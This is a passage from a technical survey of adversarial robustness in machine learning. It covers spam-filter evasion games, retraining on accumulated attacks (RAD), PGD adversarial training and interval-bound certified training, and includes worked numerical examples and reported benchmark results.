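Blocking a legitimate transaction costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of its amount. Raising $G$ by €1 costs the bank €1 for every fraud but saves it $\ell$ euros for every legitimate transaction above $G$. The best $G$ makes the total cost and saving equal, so the share of legitimate transactions above it is $0.00172 / (0.99828\,\ell)$. This share is 29% for $\ell = 0.006$ and 2.3% for $\ell = 0.074$. The rules Roussillon and Loiseau computed flag a €700 transaction with probability about 0.9 when $\ell = 0.006$ and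 about 0.1 when $\ell = 0.074$.

The dataset has 31 columns, but the payoffs in this example depend only on the amount, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method can use many features well. The defender must know how much each type of attacker would gain from each input, and that knowledge replaces most of what a classifier usually has to learn from data.

The assumption that one side's gain is the other's loss also excludes the editing costs in Li and Vorobeychik's model, because a spammer loses something by rewriting an email but the filter's operator gains nothing. Repeated attempts are another problem. If the defender flips a new coin for every email, a spammer whose message gets through one time in ten can send it about ten times to get one through.

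### Optimal transport and the lowest possible risk

Exact methods can also calculate the best performance any classifier could achieve, without finding a classifier that works on new emails. Vos and Verwer's matching bound does this for two classes. *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification* (Penka, 2024) uses a generalisation to many classes that comes from optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

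The attacker can move each data point by at most $\varepsilon$. A group of points from different classes is in conflict if a single location lies within $\varepsilon$ of all of them, because the attacker can make them identical. The linear program divides the weight of each data point, $1/N$, among groups that contain it, and minimises the total weight of the groups used. One minus that minimum is the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve. If the dataset consists of three points of different classes, and the attacker can move them all to one location, one group covers them and the risk is at least two thirds.

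The bound covers randomised classifiers, which can do better than fixed ones. Suppose three points can meet in pairs but not all together. A fixed classifier must choose one of the two points' labels at each of the three meeting places. It classifies a point correctly only if it chooses that point's label at both of the point's meeting places. This can happen for at most one point, so the classifier makes at least two errors. A classifier that chooses between the two labels at random, with equal probability, labels each point correctly half the time. The program gives each pair half of each member's weight, for a total of $\tfrac{3}{2N}$. With $N = 3$ this is one half, so the lowest possible risk is also one half.

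The number of features affects only the time needed to check whether points can meet. The program has one constraint per data point and one variable per possible group, so its size depends on the number of examples and classes:

| Classes | Points per class | Possible groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1,586 | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 100 | more than $10^{20}$ |

Spam filtering has two classes and is relatively easy. With ten classes, there are too many groups to list, but an optimal solution needs at most $N$ of them. Penka starts with each point in its own group and solves the program. He then creates new groups by adding, swapping or removing points in the groups that the current solution uses, and solves it again. If the search stops before it finds the optimum, its result is still a valid lower bound on the risk, because adding the missing groups could only raise the bound.

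The calculation assumes that the attacker finds the meeting places. A spammer with only a few test emails may miss them, so a filter could do better than the bound against that spammer.

### Two-layer networks

Training a neural network is usually not convex even without an attacker, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes

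$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0, u_j \cdot x)$$

On the training set, each hidden unit is on for some examples and off for the others. If we knew this pattern for every unit, each output would be linear in the products $v_j = a_j u_j$, and training would be a convex problem. A convex reformulation gives every possible pattern its own weight vectors, one for positive and one for negative $a_j$. Linear constraints keep each vector consistent with its pattern. If the network has enough hidden units, the reformulated problem has the same minimum as the original.

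The difficulty is the number of patterns. With $N$ examples whose feature vectors have rank $r$, meaning that they span only $r$ independent directions, there are at most

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

| Rank | Upper limit on patterns with 1,000 examples |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 million |
| 10 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 30 | about $10^{56}$ |

The rank of the data can be much lower than the number of features. If 2,000 measurements are all linear combinations of the same three quantities, the rank is at most three, and the complete program is large but may be manageable. Word data rarely have such a low rank.

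Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi have developed convex reformulations of adversarial training for these networks. One way to include a norm-bounded attacker is to require that no permitted change to a training example switches any hidden unit on or off. The network is then linear around each example, and the dual-norm formula gives the exact worst-case loss. But this requirement excludes many networks. Even those that Tjeng and colleagues trained with a provable bound had well over 100 undecided units per image on average. The best network may also be excluded, so the minimum of this convex program is only an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk.

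For two-layer networks, Maurya and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a difference of two convex functions and claim that standard algorithms for such problems reach the global optimum. These algorithms generally guarantee only a stationary point, so it is safer to treat the resulting attacks as approximate.

In practice one would sample only some of the activation patterns. The smaller program is still convex, and a solver can still find its exact minimum, but this is no longer guaranteed to be the minimum of the original training problem. Leaving out a pattern excludes every network that needs it, so the minimum can only stay the same or rise. The computed loss is still correct for the network returned, because the constraints cover every permitted attack on the training examples.

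## Retraining on accumulated attacks

When the problem has no convenient structure, a simple alternative to exact training is to collect the altered emails, label them as spam and train again. In a small example from Li's slides, a filter blocks emails that score above 1. It gives "cheap" a weight of 1 and "mortgage" 1.5, so an email with both words scores 2.5. The spammer adds "Joy" and "Oregon", which have weights of −1 each, and the score drops to 0.5. Retraining changes the four weights to 1.5, 2, −0.5 and −0.5, so the altered email now scores 2.5. But the spammer can then delete "mortgage" to bring the score back to 0.5.

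Retraining once is therefore not enough, and Li and Vorobeychik also criticise earlier methods for this. RAD simulates the whole exchange between the spammers and the classifier during training, and continues until the spammers have no new attacks.

### The algorithm

RAD repeats three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and all the attacks collected so far.
2. Use the attack oracle to compute each spammer's response to this classifier, always starting from the ideal email.
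3. Add each response that isn't already in that spammer's collection, label it as spam, and return to step 1. Stop if there are no new responses.

RAD never removes an attack from the training data. A spammer who gives up on evading the filter and sends the ideal email adds nothing to the data, which already contains that email.

The attacks are fixed data by the time the learner trains on them, so training a linear filter with the hinge loss is an ordinary convex problem, without the yes-or-no variables that SMA needs to represent the spammers' choices. The training set starts with 1,586 spam emails, and each of the 20 rounds except the last adds at most 1,586 more. The total is therefore at most 31,720 spam emails, which is small even with 2,000 features.

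RAD also works with any learning algorithm that accepts labelled examples, including neural networks and naive Bayes filters. Li and colleagues describe two ways to save time. One is to cluster the spam emails, as in SMA. In their experiments, clustering shortened the running time and left accuracy fairly stable. The other is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, so the learner only has to process the newly added attacks.

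### Two rounds on the three-word example

The three-word training set from earlier has the spam emails 100 and 110 and the benign emails 001 and 011, where the digits stand for "free", "prize" and "meeting". Each spammer has a budget of 1. If two attacks cost the same, the spammer picks the one that is worse for the learner. If they are still tied, the spammer deletes a word instead of adding one. The regularisation constant $\delta$ is tiny, so it only affects the choice between filters with the same hinge loss.

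| Round | Filter | Response of the sender of 100 | Response of the sender of 110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 000 (new) | 010 (new) |
| 2 | (1, 1, −2) | 101 (new) | 111 (new) |
| 3 | (3, 1, −2) | 000 | gives up |

In the first round, both spam emails score 1, and both senders get through by deleting "free". Blocking 010 then requires a positive weight on "prize". But the benign email 011 also contains "prize", so the learner makes the weight on "meeting" more negative to compensate. Both spammers exploit this in the second round by adding "meeting". The third filter raises the weight on "free" to 3, which blocks both attacks. The sender of 100 can only fall back on the empty email, which is already in the training data, so RAD stops.

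Only the empty email has a loss, so the total is 1 (apart from regularisation). This is the minimum adversarial risk for a budget of 1, so RAD has found an optimal filter here.

### The guarantee

Let $N_i$ be the set of attacks collected for spam email $x_i$. RAD's training loss in the last round is

$$L_N(w) = \sum_{i:\,y_i=-1} \ell(f(x_i), -1) + \sum_{i:\,y_i=+1} \;\sum_{x' \in N_i \cup \{x_i\}} \ell(f(x'), +1) + \delta \lVert w \rVert_1$$

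Li and colleagues prove that this loss is never below the optimal adversarial risk. If $\bar w$ minimises $L_N$, then for every $w$

$$L_N(w) \;\ge\; L_N(\bar w) \;\ge\; L_A(\bar w; O) \;\ge\; \min_{w'} L_A(w'; O)$$

The first inequality holds because $\bar w$ minimises the training loss. The second holds because RAD has stopped, so every spammer's response to $\bar w$ is already in the training data. The training loss includes the loss on that response and on the spammer's other versions. Losses are never negative, so leaving out the other versions cannot increase the total, and what remains is the adversarial risk of $\bar w$. The last inequality holds because no filter's risk is below the minimum.

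Only the first inequality requires exact training. Training a neural network usually does not reach the global minimum, but if RAD has stopped, the network's training loss is still at least as large as its adversarial risk.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof uses the oracle's response to the final filter, so the bound applies only to attackers who respond as the oracle does. If the oracle is approximate, a real spammer may find an evasion that the oracle missed, and the actual risk can be higher than RAD's training loss.

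Ties cause a similar problem. Against the filter (1, 1, −2), the sender of 100 can delete "free" for a loss of 1 or add "meeting" for a loss of 2, at the same cost. If the oracle always chose the deletion, the proof would not cover a spammer who chose the addition. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the best response is unique. They show that this holds for attackers who balance evasion against cost if the features are continuous and the classifier's score is a convex function of them. Neither the assumption nor this argument fits binary features well, because equal costs make ties common.

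RAD must also stop by itself. Li and colleagues mention that in practice it can instead run for a fixed number of rounds or until the weights hardly change. Either way, the training data may still lack some spammer's best response, in which case the second inequality can fail.

The learner can't remove or reweight the added attacks. Giving each spammer's versions a combined weight of 1 would keep spam from outweighing the benign email, but it would also average the loss over those versions. If only one of a spammer's five versions gets through, with a loss of 1, the average loss is 0.2. The spammer will send that version, so the average understates the risk by a factor of five.

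### What the bound is worth

An email with ten added variants counts eleven times in RAD's training loss but only once in the adversarial risk. If the filter has a loss of 0.5 on each version, the email contributes 5.5 to the training loss and 0.5 to the adversarial risk.

This can also distort the choice of filter. Suppose that all eleven versions and ten benign emails contain the same word, and the filter must either block all of these emails or let them all through. If we count only errors, letting them through adds 1 to the adversarial risk and blocking them adds 10. In RAD's training data, however, letting them through counts as 11 errors, so RAD blocks them, raising ten false alarms to stop one spammer.

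The three-word example shows the same effect if the budget is 2. The first two rounds are the same as before, but in the third the sender of 110 deletes "free" and adds "meeting" instead of giving up. This produces 011, an exact copy of a benign email. RAD adds the copy to the training data as spam, and the hinge losses on the email and its copy again add up to at least 2.

The fourth filter is (2, 1, −1). The sender of 110 now deletes both words and sends the empty email, which this spammer hasn't sent before. The empty email always has a loss of 1, so adding it doesn't change the filter, and RAD stops after the fifth round.

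| Filter | RAD's final training loss | Adversarial risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1, −1), chosen by RAD | 4 | 3 |
| (2, 0, −1), the best filter | 5 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0), which lets everything through | 10 | 4 |

RAD rejects the best filter, (2, 0, −1), because RAD adds up the losses on four variants that the sender of 110 used against different filters. Those losses total 4, but this spammer would send only one of the variants, 010, against the best filter, for a loss of 1.

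RAD's bound of 4 is also no better than the risk of a filter that does nothing. Any filter's adversarial risk is an upper bound on the minimum, and one can calculate the risk of RAD's filter from the attacks in the last round. In this example it is 3, which is a tighter bound than the training loss. To know how far a filter is from optimal, one needs a lower bound on the minimum, which RAD doesn't provide.

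Using the largest loss among each spammer's versions, instead of the sum, would give a tighter bound. The proof still works, because the largest loss is at least as high as the loss on the version the spammer sends. For the filter (2, 1, −1) and the attacks in the table, this bound is 3, which equals the filter's risk. But the learner would need a modified training algorithm, and the main attraction of RAD is that it works with existing ones.

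### How many rounds it takes

With binary features, RAD eventually stops, because every round except the last adds at least one new email to some spammer's collection and there are only $2^n$ possible emails. With 1,586 spammers and 30 features, the resulting upper bound is about 1.7 trillion rounds.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the runs that met the stopping condition took between 5 and 20 rounds. This is far below the limit, which is unsurprising because most attacks stay useless once the learner has trained on them. However, the observation covers only their data and attackers, and there is no proof that the number of rounds grows slowly with $n$.

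For continuous features, retraining is no longer even guaranteed to stop, because the spammer can always make a slightly different change. A practical implementation would have to treat nearly identical attacks as the same, or stop when the filter barely changes.

### Searching for attacks one feature at a time

The exact attacks described earlier cover linear filters with simple costs. For other classifiers, Li and colleagues propose coordinate greedy search, which needs only scores from the classifier. It is a heuristic for minimising the BECS attacker's simplified objective, $Q(x') = f(x') + c(x', x)$. The search picks a feature at random and changes it if that lowers $Q$. For a binary feature, it compares the two values, and for a continuous one, it takes a small step in the direction that lowers $Q$. It repeats this until $Q$ hardly improves. If the filter still blocks the result, the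 search returns the ideal email.

The search can get stuck at a point that no single change improves. For example, suppose an email has a score of 1.47 and two useful changes are available, A with a gain of 1.45 and B with a gain of 1.5. With the exponential cost function from the 30-feature experiment and $\lambda = 1$, the first change costs about 1.40 and the second about 1.54. If the search tries A first, it makes that change, and B is then no longer worth its cost. The score stays at 0.02, so the filter still blocks the email. Swapping A for B would be an improvement, but it requires two changes at once. If the search tries B first, the score falls to −0.03 and the email gets through.

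Li and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. If A and B are the only features that can change, each run has an even chance of finding the better attack, so ten independent runs will all miss it about one time in a thousand. But 30 binary features give about a billion possible starting points, and if the search reaches the optimum from only one of them, it will need about a billion runs. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that convergence can be exponentially slow, but report that in their experiments the failure rate fell quickly with few restarts.

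### A bound for approximate attacks

Li and colleagues extend their guarantee to a search that sometimes fails. Let $B$ be the number of spam emails and $p_L$ the probability that a search with $L$ starting points returns a suboptimal attack. They measure adversarial risk by the number of errors (plus the regularisation term), so each failed search can hide at most one error. The expected number of failures is $Bp_L$, and a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events strays above its average, adds a safety margin. With probability at least $1 - p$, the optimal adversarial risk is at most RAD's training loss plus

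$$Bp_L + \frac{\sqrt{(\ln p)^2 - 8Bp_L \ln p} - \ln p}{2}$$

For 1,000 spam emails and 95% confidence ($p = 0.05$), the allowance is:

| Chance that a search fails | Expected failures | Allowance in errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 126 |

If 1% of searches fail, the allowance is about 19 errors, with 10 for the expected failures and about 9 as a safety margin. This is tolerable if the filter misses 200 spam emails under attack, but large if it misses 5.

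The calculation depends on an estimate of $p_L$, which one can measure only where the optimal attack is known. It also assumes that failures are independent and equally likely for every email. That assumption is doubtful because RAD stops when the search finds nothing new, so a round in which the search misses several attacks is more likely than other rounds to be the last. The learner has also trained on the attacks that the search can find, so the remaining attacks may be mainly ones that the search misses. For both reasons, the failure rate against the final filter may be higher than the average over many filters.

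### RAD and SMA at 30 features

The 30-feature comparison on Enron emails uses the F1 score, which combines the share of spam that the filter blocks with the share of blocked emails that are spam. Li and colleagues report that RAD was nearly as good as SMA and much faster, and that an ordinary support vector machine was far more fragile under attack, but they give no exact scores.

They add that RAD was especially close to SMA when the penalty for changing an email was reasonably high. This is the easier case, because spammers who change little do little harm to any filter. The choice of training method matters more when the penalty is low, and the remark suggests that the gap between RAD and SMA was wider in that case.

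In the experiment, RAD came close to SMA, the best available method, on one dataset with few features. Li and colleagues conclude that RAD is "nearly indistinguishable from optimal", but they treat SMA's result as the optimum, which SMA may have missed because it relies on clustering and approximate attacks. SMA couldn't run at larger sizes, so nobody has measured how far RAD is from the optimum there.

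### RAD with 784 and 2,000 features

Li and colleagues then tested RAD without SMA, using 2,000 features from the Enron emails and the 784 pixels of the MNIST digits. They trained logistic regression (a linear classifier with a smooth loss), support vector machines and neural networks with three hidden layers, each with and without RAD.

The ordinary classifiers performed much worse under attack when the penalty for changing features was small, especially on the Enron data. With RAD, accuracy, precision and recall stayed high and hardly depended on the penalty. The neural network was the most robust of the ordinary classifiers when features were continuous, but the least robust on the Enron data with 2,000 binary features. RAD made all the classifiers considerably more robust in both cases.

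The extra spam in the training data could have made the filters worse at handling ordinary email. Li and colleagues checked for a similar effect on MNIST by testing on unaltered digits. RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training, and was sometimes better. But MNIST is fairly easy to classify, so this is weaker evidence about spam filters, where false alarms are a bigger concern.

RAD also worked with more than two classes. In one experiment, the digits 1 and 4 were the malicious classes, and the attacker altered them to look like a 2 or a 7 to the classifier. Accuracy stayed near perfect after retraining.

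The high accuracy is useful evidence even though the optimum is unknown. If a filter misclassifies 2% of emails under attack, the best possible filter can improve on it by at most two percentage points on the same emails. This reasoning requires strong test attacks. For the linear classifiers with convex costs and continuous features, the search finds the optimal attack for the attacker's simplified objective. For the neural networks it may not, so their measured accuracy could be too high.

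### Attackers who don't follow the model

RAD still needs a model of the attacker, and that model may be wrong. To test this, Li and colleagues retrained a filter with the oracle that imitates people's attempts to get 10 emails past a filter, then tried it on the emails those people had written. It caught more of them than an ordinary filter did.

This is better evidence than their test on the Enron data, which used the same simulated attacker. But all the human attacks started from the same 10 emails, and the imitation came from the same experiment, so the result may not hold for other spammers or emails.

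They also trained filters against one cost function and tested them against another. In one test on binary features, the defender assumed an exponential cost, but the attacker's cost was quadratic. RAD still defended effectively, but the two attackers were more alike than their cost functions suggest. When features are binary and equally costly to change, both attackers would choose the same attack for any given number of changes, and they differ only in how many changes are worthwhile.

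A harder test let the attacker substitute words at no cost while the defender assumed an exponential cost. From tests like this, Li and Vorobeychik concluded in 2018 that RAD is considerably robust to several kinds of mistake in the model.

All of these attackers change features directly, whereas a malware writer has to change a file, and the file must still work. *How Robust is Robust ML?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined whether simplified models that work directly on features help against evasion in PDF malware detection. For detectors that look at a file's structure, such models appeared to be of limited use, while retraining on attacks carried out on real files worked. RAD can use such attacks too, but each one takes much longer to produce than a change to a list of zeros and ones.

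### Discarding old attacks

A common form of adversarial training discards the old attacks in every round. The attacker responds to the current classifier, and the learner then trains only on those responses. Li and Vorobeychik point out that RAD's guarantee doesn't cover methods that replace the original examples in this way. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that this alternation may never converge, even with a linear classifier and an attacker who responds optimally.

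In this model, a feature has an average of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, and the attacker can move the feature's value by up to $\varepsilon$. The feature is non-robust if $\lvert\mu\rvert \le \varepsilon$, because the attacker can then move its average to zero or past it.

Suppose the only feature is 0.1 for every spam email and −0.1 for every benign one, and an attacker can move it by 0.3 in either class. Ordinary training gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker then moves spam down to −0.2 and benign email up to 0.2. Retraining only on these altered emails makes the weight negative, because spam now has the lower value. The attacker then moves spam up to 0.4 and benign email down to −0.4, and retraining on those emails makes the weight positive again.

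The two classes are symmetric, so we need to follow only the spam. The table compares alternating training with a version of RAD that collects attacks for both classes. The weights minimise the hinge loss with almost no regularisation.

| Round | Alternating: spam values in training | Weight | RAD: spam values in training | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −5 | 0.1, −0.2 | −5 |
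| 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −5 | nothing new, so it stops | |

Alternating training switches between −5 and 2.5 forever. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of any non-robust feature can't keep the same sign from one round to the next. The weight could still shrink to zero, and training would then converge. To rule this out, they consider data with one reliable feature and many non-robust ones that are only weakly related to the label. With enough non-robust features and strong enough regularisation, the learner keeps using them, and the weights never converge.

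Balcan and colleagues' game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the one they construct, the attacker moves each non-robust feature just far enough for its average to be zero in both classes. The feature then carries no useful information, so the learner gives it a weight of zero. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which minimises the worst-case risk because one player's gain is the other's loss.

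A learner can find this classifier without alternating by substituting the formula for the worst-case attack into the training loss, as described earlier for linear classifiers, and minimising the result directly. Balcan and colleagues compared the two approaches on 10,000 synthetic training examples. The weights kept fluctuating under alternating training and were more stable under direct minimisation. The classifier from alternating training labelled every unaltered test example correctly, but the attacker could make it mislabel every one of them.

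These results apply to an attacker who always changes the features, even when the label stays the same. Li and Vorobeychik's spammers send their ideal email if they can't get through. For attackers who act only if they can change the label, Balcan and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues that no equilibrium exists when both sides use fixed strategies, so the two sides can't reach a stable outcome by responding to each other in turn.

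RAD avoids the cycle in the table because it keeps both attacks, but it stops at a poor filter. With a weight of 2.5, the attacker moves spam to −0.2 and the hinge loss on each email is 1.5, whereas a weight of 0 would give a loss of 1. RAD chooses 2.5 because it adds up the losses on all three versions of each email, which total 2.25 at that weight and 3 at zero. A learner that counted only the largest of the three losses would choose a weight of 0, which is optimal.

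## Approximate training and certificates for large networks

Marro and Lombardi compared heuristic and exact attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 features (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). RAD stores every attack it finds, but the usual method for networks that classify such images computes a new attack each time a training image comes up and accepts attacks that may not be optimal.

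### A few steps uphill, then an update

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that most later work builds on. The objective is the familiar one with a worst-case attacker,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $S$ for the permitted changes. To approximate the inner maximum, they use projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the permitted changes and repeats

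$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step uses the gradient to move every feature by a fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down, in whichever direction would increase the loss. $\Pi$ then returns any feature that has passed its limit to that limit. After a few steps, the learner updates the weights using the altered image as the training example.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255, and computed each attack in seven gradient steps of size 2. Each image therefore needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. More features make each gradient slower to compute, but the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

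There is no proof that seven steps come close to the maximum loss. As evidence that they do, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The attacks ended in different places, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

Danskin's theorem does not fully justify the weight updates used in adversarial training. It says that a small step against the gradient, computed at the worst attack, lowers the worst-case loss. But the theorem requires the true worst attack and a smooth loss, whereas PGD may not find the worst attack and ReLU units make the loss non-smooth. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" still reports that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

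### Two hidden units and one input

A small network shows what can go wrong. It has one input $x$ and two hidden ReLU units, and its score is

$$f(x) = 1.8 - \max(0,\, x + 0.5) - \max(0,\, -3x - 1)$$

A positive score is correct. The original input $x = 0$ has a score of 1.3, and the attacker can change $x$ by up to 1 in either direction.

At $x = 0$ the first unit is on and the second is off, so the score falls as $x$ rises. An attack that starts there moves to $x = 1$, where the score is 0.3, and stops, so the network seems to withstand it. But at $x = -1$ the second unit outputs 2 and the score is −0.2, so the network misclassifies the input. The hinge loss is 0.7 at the point the attack found and 1.2 at the worst point.

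The loss found by an attack cannot exceed the true worst-case loss, which is the maximum over all permitted points. An approximate attack therefore gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk, and gradient-based training minimises an estimate that may be too low. Training on $x = 1$ may not even help at $x = -1$, because the update changes only the constant 1.8 and the first unit, which is off at $x = -1$.

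Random restarts help here, as in coordinate greedy search, because a third of the starting points lead to the true worst point. The corresponding share for 3,072 inputs is unknown.

### Stronger attacks on the same network

A trained network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large gradient step, reduced this to 56.1%. Seven PGD steps reduced it to 50.0%, and 20 steps to 45.8%. Each of these figures is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly under every permitted change.

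Mądry and colleagues also describe an earlier defence, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, whose reported robustness was impossible. Its designers tested it only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since no pixel is more than 0.5 from the middle of the scale. If there are ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than 10% right.

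Training against weak attacks can also leave a network with no robustness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained with ten PGD steps to those trained with N-FGSM, which needs less computation and takes one gradient step from a noisy starting point. It tests both with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

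| Limit on the change | Trained with N-FGSM | Trained with ten PGD steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 22.68% | 23.78% |
| 16/255 | 10.30% | 10.93% |
| 32/255 | 0.00% | 4.13% |

At the smaller limits the cheap attack is almost as good to train against. At 32/255 it fails completely.

RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, also tests them with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 of its entries for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. On average, they classified 87.49% of unaltered images and 53.44% of attacked ones correctly. The most robust entry reached 93.6% and 75.28%, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% on unaltered images. The entries date from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods may do better.

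That model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training to block small variations around a feature's average. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson first. Both networks have the same very large architecture, WideResNet-94-16, so the disagreement may only be about whether to count the modified version separately. Blocking small variations can also hide useful gradients from an attack, so it matters that AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

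Robust accuracy on this benchmark has risen from about 46% to about 75% since 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than 20 PGD steps. Networks now resist known attacks better, but this doesn't prove that any particular image is safe.

### Interval bounds

Certified training approaches the worst-case loss from above. The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. For the small network with $x$ between −1 and 1, the ranges are:

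| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x + 0.5$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| output of the first unit | 0 | 1.5 |
| $-3x - 1$ | −4 | 2 |
| output of the second unit | 0 | 2 |
| score | −1.7 | 1.8 |

The lowest score is $1.8 - 1.5 - 2 = -1.7$. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, input ranges from $l$ to $u$ give the lower limits

$$W_+ l + W_- u + b$$

where $W_+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_-$ only the negative ones. Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the upper limits. This takes roughly as long as running the network twice.

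No permitted input scores below −1.7, so the hinge loss is at most 2.7. But no input scores that low either. The first unit reaches 1.5 only at $x = 1$ and the second reaches 2 only at $x = -1$, whereas the interval calculation lets both happen at once. How much this matters depends on how far the attacker can move the input:

| Limit on the change | Lowest score found by the attack from $x = 0$ | True lowest score | Interval bound |
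| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −1.7 |

With a limit of 0.5, the interval bound is positive, which certifies that the input is safe. With a limit of 0.75, the input is still safe, but the bound can't prove it. With a limit of 1, the input is unsafe, but the gradient attack makes it look safe.

Because interval bounds are loose, minimising the interval loss can make a network worse at classifying other inputs. One way to bring the loss to zero in the last row is to raise the constant by 2.7, from 1.8 to 4.5, whereas an increase of 1.2 would be enough with exact bounds. The constant is added to every input's score, so the larger increase mislabels inputs of the opposite class that used to score between −2.7 and −1.2, which the smaller increase would have left correctly labelled. Another way is to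 remove the second unit. The bound then equals the true lowest score of 0.3, but the network may need that unit to classify other inputs.

Training with looser bounds can produce better networks, even though tighter bounds are better for checking a finished network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that the loosest bounds give the best training results because the resulting loss is smoother. With tighter methods, the loss changes more abruptly as the weights change, which makes it harder to minimise.

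### Mixing the two bounds

The most accurate certified networks now come from mixing an attack loss with an interval loss:

$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{attack loss} + \alpha \times \text{interval loss}$$

In the small example, the attack loss is 0.7 and the interval loss is 2.7, so $\alpha = 0.25$ gives exactly the true loss of 1.2. But in training the true loss is unknown, and the best $\alpha$ differs between networks and datasets. The mixture is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true loss, so a low training loss no longer guarantees robustness. The certificates come from running an exact verifier on the trained network.

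Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use a variant called AD-CERT. They first train a teacher network against PGD attacks. They then train a student network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals, with an interval loss that keeps the student easy to verify. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs are somewhat larger, they varied $\alpha$ between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering $\alpha$ made the student more accurate. It also raised the share of images with a certificate at first, but that share collapsed once $\alpha$ fell below a certain point.

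Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier finds a certificate. The results that Melis and colleagues compare include:

| Images | Limit | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | intervals only | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | intervals only | 48.51% | 35.28% |
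| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | intervals only | 26.77% | 19.82% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |

SortNet is an architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any input feature. It does best at a perturbation radius of 8/255, where mixing attacks into training hardly raises certified accuracy.

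Certificates remove most of the uncertainty about a network's robustness. At 8/255, the AD-CERT student withstands AutoAttack on 36.69% of images and has certificates for 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. Its teacher, which has the same architecture, scores higher both on unaltered images (73.55%) and under AutoAttack (41.99%). But the verifier couldn't certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma ran a larger check on a similar teacher, which scored 41.62% under AutoAttack, and obtained no certificates for the first 500 images.

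So the proofs for these teachers are consistent with almost any robust accuracy from zero up to the AutoAttack figure. Marro and Lombardi's comparison of heuristic and exact attacks suggests that the true value is near the top of this range, although the comparison was possible only on small networks. An operator who wants proofs has to accept a network whose accuracy on unaltered images is 20 percentage points lower.

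These methods would need adapting for spam. If every word can be present or absent, the interval for each feature runs from 0 to 1, which allows the spammer to send any email. If the spammer can change at most $k$ words, one could instead bound each first-layer unit by adding its $k$ largest gains. Each unit's bound would be exact, but the bounds for different units would be based on different changes, and the later layers would add the usual looseness. De Palma notes that all the benchmarks in this work use images and that other kinds of data, such as language, bring further difficulties.

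### Randomised smoothing

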